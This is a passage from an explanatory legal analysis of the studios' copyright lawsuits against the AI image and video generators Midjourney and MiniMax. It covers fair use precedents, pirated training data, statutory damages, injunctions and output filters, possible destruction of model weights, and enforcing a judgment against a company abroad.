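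Judges have split on whether harm to a market for AI training data counts against fair use. Bibas thought it was enough that Ross had affected a potential market for such data, and said it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools, according to Ballard Spahr (2025). Alsup held that the Copyright Act gave the authors no right to that market. Chhabria rejected the argument about lost licensing fees as circular, though he welcomed the one about market dilution. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics, partly because the publishers wanted her to define a licensing market while the question of fair use "remains unsettled", according to Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*.

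Rights-holders reply that a market for training licences already exists. The Copyright Alliance cites agreements between the New York Times and Amazon, the Associated Press and OpenAI, and Universal Music and Stability AI, among others. In film, the studio Lionsgate agreed in 2024 to let Runway train a custom model on its catalogue. Disney's abandoned agreement with OpenAI is a weaker example, because its announced terms covered characters in outputs and did not mention training. The Copyright Alliance also lists Getty's deal with the search company Perplexity, but that deal is about displaying pictures.

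These deals weaken the objection but do not remove it. Some AI companies may have paid to avoid a lawsuit, which does not prove that the law required them to pay. Others paid for things that scraping cannot provide, such as clean files, reliable captions or future news stories. The price of a licence covering billions of scraped images from millions of owners is unknown, and no studio could sell one.

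A judge can avoid this circular reasoning by deciding the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use, before considering lost fees. If training is highly transformative, the lost licence fee doesn't count as harm, as Chhabria found. If training mostly serves to make pictures that compete with the originals, an existing market for licences is good evidence of harm. The licensing argument therefore helps the studios mainly when they are already winning on the first factor. Midjourney also hoped to show that the studios train on unlicensed pictures themselves, but Magistrate Judge Richlin limited the records it could get.

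None of this circularity affects posters. Disney had licensed those for decades before anyone built a generator.

### Pirated sources

Alsup and Chhabria also disagreed about how much it matters if training copies are pirated. Alsup treated downloading a pirated book to keep in a library and training on it as separate uses, so the fairness of the training did not excuse the download. He doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought. Chhabria treated the download as a step towards training, so he considered its purpose transformative too. He thought piracy could still matter, for example if the defendant's downloads helped the pirate sites, but the plaintiffs had not shown that they did.

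Alsup's approach is more useful to a plaintiff because it leaves them with a claim even when training is fair use. The settlement in *Bartz* came entirely from that claim.

The Copyright Office said that knowingly using pirated works should count against fair use but not settle the question by itself. The Copyright Alliance wants such use to weigh heavily. In 1985 the Supreme Court counted *The Nation*'s use of a stolen manuscript against the magazine, but in *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 software case, it was sceptical that bad faith matters to fair use at all.

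How much of this applies to Midjourney depends on where its training files came from. Holz's scrape of the internet would include official trailers, press photographs, fans' screenshots and perhaps whole films on unauthorised sites. A picture copied from a studio's own public website is not pirated in the way that a book from a pirate library is. The studios' copy of the training data should make the sources clearer. Footage from a film available only in cinemas or behind a subscription when Midjourney collected it would be hard to explain innocently, and would give the studios a claim much like the one that survived in *Bartz*.

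### How the studios' case compares with the precedents

The Copyright Office declined to give a single answer. It described a range of cases, with fair use likely for non-commercial research that does not lead to copied outputs, and unlikely for a company that takes works from pirate sources to generate competing content when licences are reasonably available. The studios would like to place Midjourney near the unlikely end. On present evidence it belongs somewhere in between, because its outputs sometimes compete with the studios' work but nobody has yet shown publicly that it used pirated films.

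*Ross* is not a perfect precedent for either side. The Third Circuit case involved a company that copied 2,243 summaries to compete with their publisher, whereas Midjourney has not copied Disney's work to start a film studio. On the other hand, Ross lost even though its users never saw what it had copied, while the studios have pages of exhibits showing that Midjourney's users can. It is also unclear why the outcome should depend on whether the AI is generative. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025) calls that distinction, as Judge Bibas drew it, murky. Generating something new makes a use more transformative, but it also allows the product to compete with far more works.

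A split result is quite possible. A judge could hold that training on publicly posted stills was fair use, that training on any pirated films was not, and that generated pictures of Yoda infringe regardless of what the model was trained on. Midjourney could then keep training on such stills but would owe large damages.

### Which court might rule next

The case most like the studios' lawsuits is about music. Concord, Universal Music and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over both the training on lyrics and Claude's resulting output. Judge Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, Law360 reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she was less patient and called Anthropic's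 arguments "slippery" because she could not get a clear answer about the kinds of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

Her difficulty would be worse with pictures. Lyrics mostly either repeat a song's words or do not, while Midjourney's outputs range from near-copies of film frames to images that resemble no film.

Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November a federal judge in California dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to amend their claims. The judge did not rule on fair use.

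In New York, OpenAI's request for summary judgment was before Judge Stein in the autumn, and the Copyright Alliance was among those opposing it. Lee also has the case against Google, which could matter more here because it includes illustrators' claims over the image generator Imagen. As of February, the schedule in that case allowed for a hearing by 11 September, though the plaintiffs had asked for more time, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026). By 6 December 2026, no fair use ruling for or against OpenAI, Google or the music generator Suno had been reported. Unless one comes sooner, the artists' hearing in San Francisco on 17 February 2027 may produce the first decision about an image generator.

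## What could the courts order, and could they enforce it?

If Midjourney's fair use defence fails, a court can make the company pay damages and order it to change its service. The order matters more, because Midjourney could afford the damages on the figures public so far. The studios suing MiniMax would also have to enforce an American judgment in Shanghai, Singapore or Hong Kong.

### Damages go by the work, not the picture

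A copyright owner who wins in the United States can claim its losses plus the infringer's profits from the copying. It can instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and either side can ask for a jury to set the amount.

Each work earns one award, however often the defendant copied it. A million pictures of Shrek taken from one film would earn Universal a single award, though a jury may set it higher when there are many copies. ConsumerAffairs' *AI on trial* estimates more than $15 million for "100 or more instances", which is right only if each instance involves a different work. The number of subscribers doesn't multiply the total either. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit refused a photographer a separate award for every retailer that had sold merchandise bearing his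 pictures, because he had not sued the retailers.

Disney and Universal (2025) attached lists of registered works to their complaint against Midjourney. The lists have 200 entries but cover 199 works, because one episode of *The Book of Boba Fett* appears twice. The table compares that total with the roughly 500,000 books in the authors' settlement with Anthropic.

| Rate per work | 199 studio works | 500,000 books |
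|---|---|---|
| $750 (minimum) | $149,250 | $375 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $5.97 million | $15 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $29.85 million | $75 billion |

Midjourney reportedly took in $300 million in 2024, so the highest figure for the 199 works is about five weeks' revenue and the lowest about four hours'. Warner Bros. also wants up to $150,000 for each of its own works, according to IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Systematic’ and ‘Willful’* (2025), which would raise the total.

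Anthropic faced far larger potential damages. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, according to McKool Smith, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. That rate is only four times the statutory minimum, but a jury that found wilful infringement could have awarded $7.5 billion at a tenth of the maximum rate. The settlement covered pirated copies, not training. At $3,000 a work, Disney and Universal would get $597,000 for all the works on their list.

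Midjourney's training data could change these sums. The studios call their lists "non-exhaustive". PayAuthors reported that Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a copy of the data, which the studios can search for more works. *The Simpsons* accounts for 47 of the 199 entries, and the series has run for about 800 episodes. In a 1990s case the Ninth Circuit treated each television episode as a separate work, and a jury later awarded $31.7 million for 440 of them. If Midjourney trained on frames from 800 registered episodes, the maximum for that series alone would be $120 million.

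The number of infringed works could shrink if the studios win only on outputs. A picture of Bart Simpson copies a design that first appeared in one early work, and the copyright in a later episode covers only what that episode added. Midjourney can argue that the picture infringes one work, not 47. If that left 40 works, one for each of 40 characters, the maximum would be $6 million. The training claim is therefore probably worth more, although the studios have published better evidence about outputs.

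Midjourney will also deny that it acted wilfully, since two judges found in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use. Those rulings help it less with pictures of Yoda made after Disney's letter of November 2024. MiniMax had much less warning. The studios wrote to it on 27 August 2025, naming about 50 characters, and sued 20 days later.

If statutory damages look too small, the studios can claim Midjourney's profits instead. They would have to prove only its revenue, and Midjourney would have to prove its costs and how much of its profit came from other factors. Its reported revenue for 2023 and 2024 was about $500 million, so the studios' characters would need to account for at least 6% of that, before deducting costs, to exceed the $29.85 million in statutory damages. The samples of subscribers' prompts should help estimate that share.

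Rights-holders may collect little of a large award. In 2019 a Los Angeles jury ordered VidAngel, a streaming service that let viewers skip swearing and nudity in films, to pay Disney and Warner Bros. $62.4 million over 819 titles. VidAngel was already in bankruptcy, and it settled the next year for $9.9 million, payable over 14 years.

Many illustrators cannot claim statutory damages. To qualify, an owner generally has to register a work before the infringement begins, or within three months of publishing it, and many artists never register theirs.

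### What an injunction would require

The studios also want an injunction, a court order that a judge can enforce with fines. Disney and Universal ask the judge to bar Midjourney from copying, displaying or distributing their works, and from offering its image or video service "without appropriate copyright protection measures". They make a matching request about Hailuo in the MiniMax case.

Georgetown Law expected such an order to force Midjourney to shut down at least temporarily, but that depends on what "appropriate" means. If a list of blocked names were enough, the company could probably comply within days. According to Сизов, David Singer, the studios' lawyer, has said that the studios want to stop Midjourney copying their films and programmes, not close its business.

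Winning the case would not automatically bring an injunction. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, the winner must show that:

- it has suffered an injury that cannot be undone;
- money would not be an adequate remedy;
- the hardship to each side, taken together, favours an order;
- an order would not harm the public interest.

The dispute will mostly be about the first two. The studios argue that Midjourney takes away their control over their characters and undercuts companies that pay for licences and obey the terms. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2017, when it upheld an injunction against VidAngel. Midjourney can answer that Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI, which suggests that money could compensate for the harm. But that licence excluded actors' faces, among other conditions, and damages for past copying would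 not let Disney set such conditions on future pictures. Disney's delay is a better argument against an urgent order before trial, because it sued seven months after its first letter.

The judge would also have to define compliance, since federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. Courts have set very different standards. In 2001 the file-swapping service Napster said its filter caught more than 99% of the songs it had to block. The judge kept it offline until it could reach 100%, and the Ninth Circuit upheld her. Napster never reopened in its old form. In the 2024 Ultraman case, the Guangzhou Internet Court told an AI image website to add measures such as keyword filters, so that ordinary prompts about Ultraman would not produce pictures substantially similar to him. No general image generator could meet the Napster standard. A generator could meet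 the Guangzhou standard, but that would do little about a prompt such as "screencap", which names no character.

### How well filters work

Blocking names is a weak filter, because generators still draw many characters from a description. In 2024 tests, He, Huang and colleagues also found that rewriting prompts was not enough, but worked much better when combined with a negative prompt, a list of words for the model to avoid. A generator normally makes one estimate of the picture with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. A negative prompt replaces the second estimate with one based on the listed words, so the exaggeration pushes the picture away from them.

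MiniMax already has a tool that could help it comply with an order to block characters. According to Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, its "Prompt Optimizer" rewrites subscribers' prompts by default before the model receives them. MiniMax could use it to remove "Darth Vader" from a prompt, but the model might still draw him from a description.

Paid services refused requests at widely different rates in the Sony researchers' test, which suggests that Midjourney can do something about the problem. The test does not show that what the studios call "simple measures" would solve it.

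A filter that checks finished pictures can catch characters nobody named, at the cost of blocking innocent pictures. Suppose a service makes a million pictures a day and 20,000 of them show protected characters. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would have these results:

- It would stop 19,000 pictures of protected characters and let 1,000 through.
- It would also block 9,800 of the other 980,000 pictures, about a third of everything it blocked.

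Real filters may do worse, since the software used to judge pictures in the He and Sony tests made far more mistakes than this. No filter can reliably tell a parody of Vader from an ordinary copy, so a strict order would also block some lawful pictures.

### Could a judge order a model destroyed?

ConsumerAffairs suggested that an injunction might make Midjourney freeze its models or rebuild them from licensed material. The studios have not explicitly asked for that. However, a ban on copying their works would cover using those works in new training, and the studios also ask for any "further relief" the judge thinks proper.

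The Copyright Act would also allow a judge, at the end of a case, to order the destruction of infringing copies and of the things used to make them, such as moulds, film negatives and "other articles". The datasets would be the simplest target if a court found the training unlawful. The weights might qualify even if they are not copies themselves, because they are a means of making copies. The studios would then not have to argue that the weights are copies, the argument that Getty lost in London.

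Judges have discretion over whether to order a model destroyed, and a model that mostly makes pictures unrelated to the studios is a poor candidate. The nearest American precedents come from the Federal Trade Commission. In 2021, for example, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. Those cases ended in agreements, so no court had to weigh a company's lawful uses against the harm. Anthropic agreed in its settlement to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

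Retraining might not remove the characters. CommonCanvas, a model trained only on openly licensed photographs, still drew SpongeBob. An order to retrain would deprive Midjourney of the benefit of any unlawful copying, but the company would still need filters. Destroying Midjourney's model would at least be feasible, because the company keeps the weights on its own servers, but nobody could recall the many copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded.

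### Bringing MiniMax to court

The studios that sued MiniMax said they aimed to hold infringers accountable "wherever they may be based", according to Scottish Legal News' *Disney sues Chinese AI giant MiniMax for copyright infringement*. They first had to deliver the complaint. Under the Hague Service Convention, an international treaty, papers for a defendant in China generally have to go through a government office, and China does not accept delivery by post.

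The studios hired specialists, who warned that delivering the court papers in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months, Levy reported. That explains the studios' answer to Judge Blumenfeld's threat in December 2025 to dismiss the case. He had said he would take silence as consent to a dismissal "without prejudice", which would have let them sue again but delayed them further. MiniMax's affiliates were in court by April 2026, sooner than the studios had feared.

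The next obstacle was jurisdiction, the court's power over a foreign company. According to AI Law Wiki, the defendants argued that "MiniMax" was only a brand name and that any American business belonged to Nanonoble in Singapore, not Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi. In May 2026 Judge Blumenfeld rejected that argument for the Shanghai company. According to Loeb & Loeb, he considered the companies' contacts with the United States as a whole because no single state had general power over them. The application to register MINIMAX as an American trade mark was enough to establish jurisdiction at this stage. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) attributes the filings to the Shanghai company.

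A trade mark application is evidence of a connection to the United States because the applicant seeks protection for a brand that it uses or intends to use in American commerce. The studios had also pointed to app sales and advertisements. The finding is preliminary, so the defendants can still contest the facts, and it does not extend American copyright law to China. If MiniMax trained Hailuo entirely in China, the studios may have to rely on the clips and pictures that reached American users, which could leave them with the smaller count of works.

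### Collecting from a foreign company

A judgment would be easiest to enforce in the United States. Customers pay for Hailuo through the American companies Apple, Google and Stripe, and a court can order such companies to hand over money they owe to a defendant. An injunction can also bind others who knowingly help the defendant break it, which might persuade the app stores to remove Hailuo. MiniMax could escape most of this pressure by leaving the American market, but that would also end most of the infringement that an American court can reach.

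MiniMax has less revenue than Midjourney but may have plenty of cash. It took in $30.5 million in 2024, according to Yicai's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, so an award of $29.85 million would equal almost a year's revenue. It expected to raise about $490 million after costs from its January 2026 listing in Hong Kong, as Liao reported in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (2025). According to MiniMax, the listed company is MiniMax Group Inc., incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The studios did not name that company in their complaint, so they could not simply collect from it.

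The other places where MiniMax might hold money have different rules:

- **Singapore and Hong Kong.** A creditor can sue on a foreign money judgment as a debt. Judges there usually ask whether the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to its court, and a trade mark application is unlikely to satisfy them. They might also refuse to enforce any part of the award that they regard as a penalty.
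- **Mainland China.** Courts have recognised some American money judgments since 2017. But guidance that the Supreme People's Court issued at the end of 2021 left intellectual property cases outside its rules on recognition.

An American order to install filters would be harder still to enforce in any of these places. If the two MiniMax affiliates defend the case through trial, courts in Singapore or Hong Kong will probably treat them as having submitted to the American court's jurisdiction. If they don't defend it, the studios could win by default and then struggle to collect abroad.

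The studios could also sue in China, where a court could directly order filters. The Ultraman awards of 10,000 and 30,000 yuan suggest they would recover very little money.

### Settlement or ruling

Because Midjourney could afford the damages for the works now listed, a settlement would probably depend on filters, future licences and the risk of an injunction. The parties can agree to terms that a judge would struggle to write into an order, such as a list of characters that they update together, regular tests or a share of revenue. A settlement with MiniMax could also require disputes to go to arbitration. China, Hong Kong and Singapore all enforce foreign arbitration awards under an international convention, so the studios might find an award under the settlement easier to enforce than a court verdict.

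Other rights-holders would gain less from a settlement. The public might never learn what was in Midjourney's training data, and an illustrator could not rely on the settlement in court.

A ruling would be riskier for both sides. If the studios lost on training, their letters to other AI companies would carry less weight. If Midjourney lost, many more owners of registered works could sue it, and it could owe damages on far more than 199 works. A trial judge's decision would not bind other courts, but a Ninth Circuit decision would bind federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, where many of the AI companies are based. An appeal could add a year or more, and a judge might suspend an injunction during the appeal.
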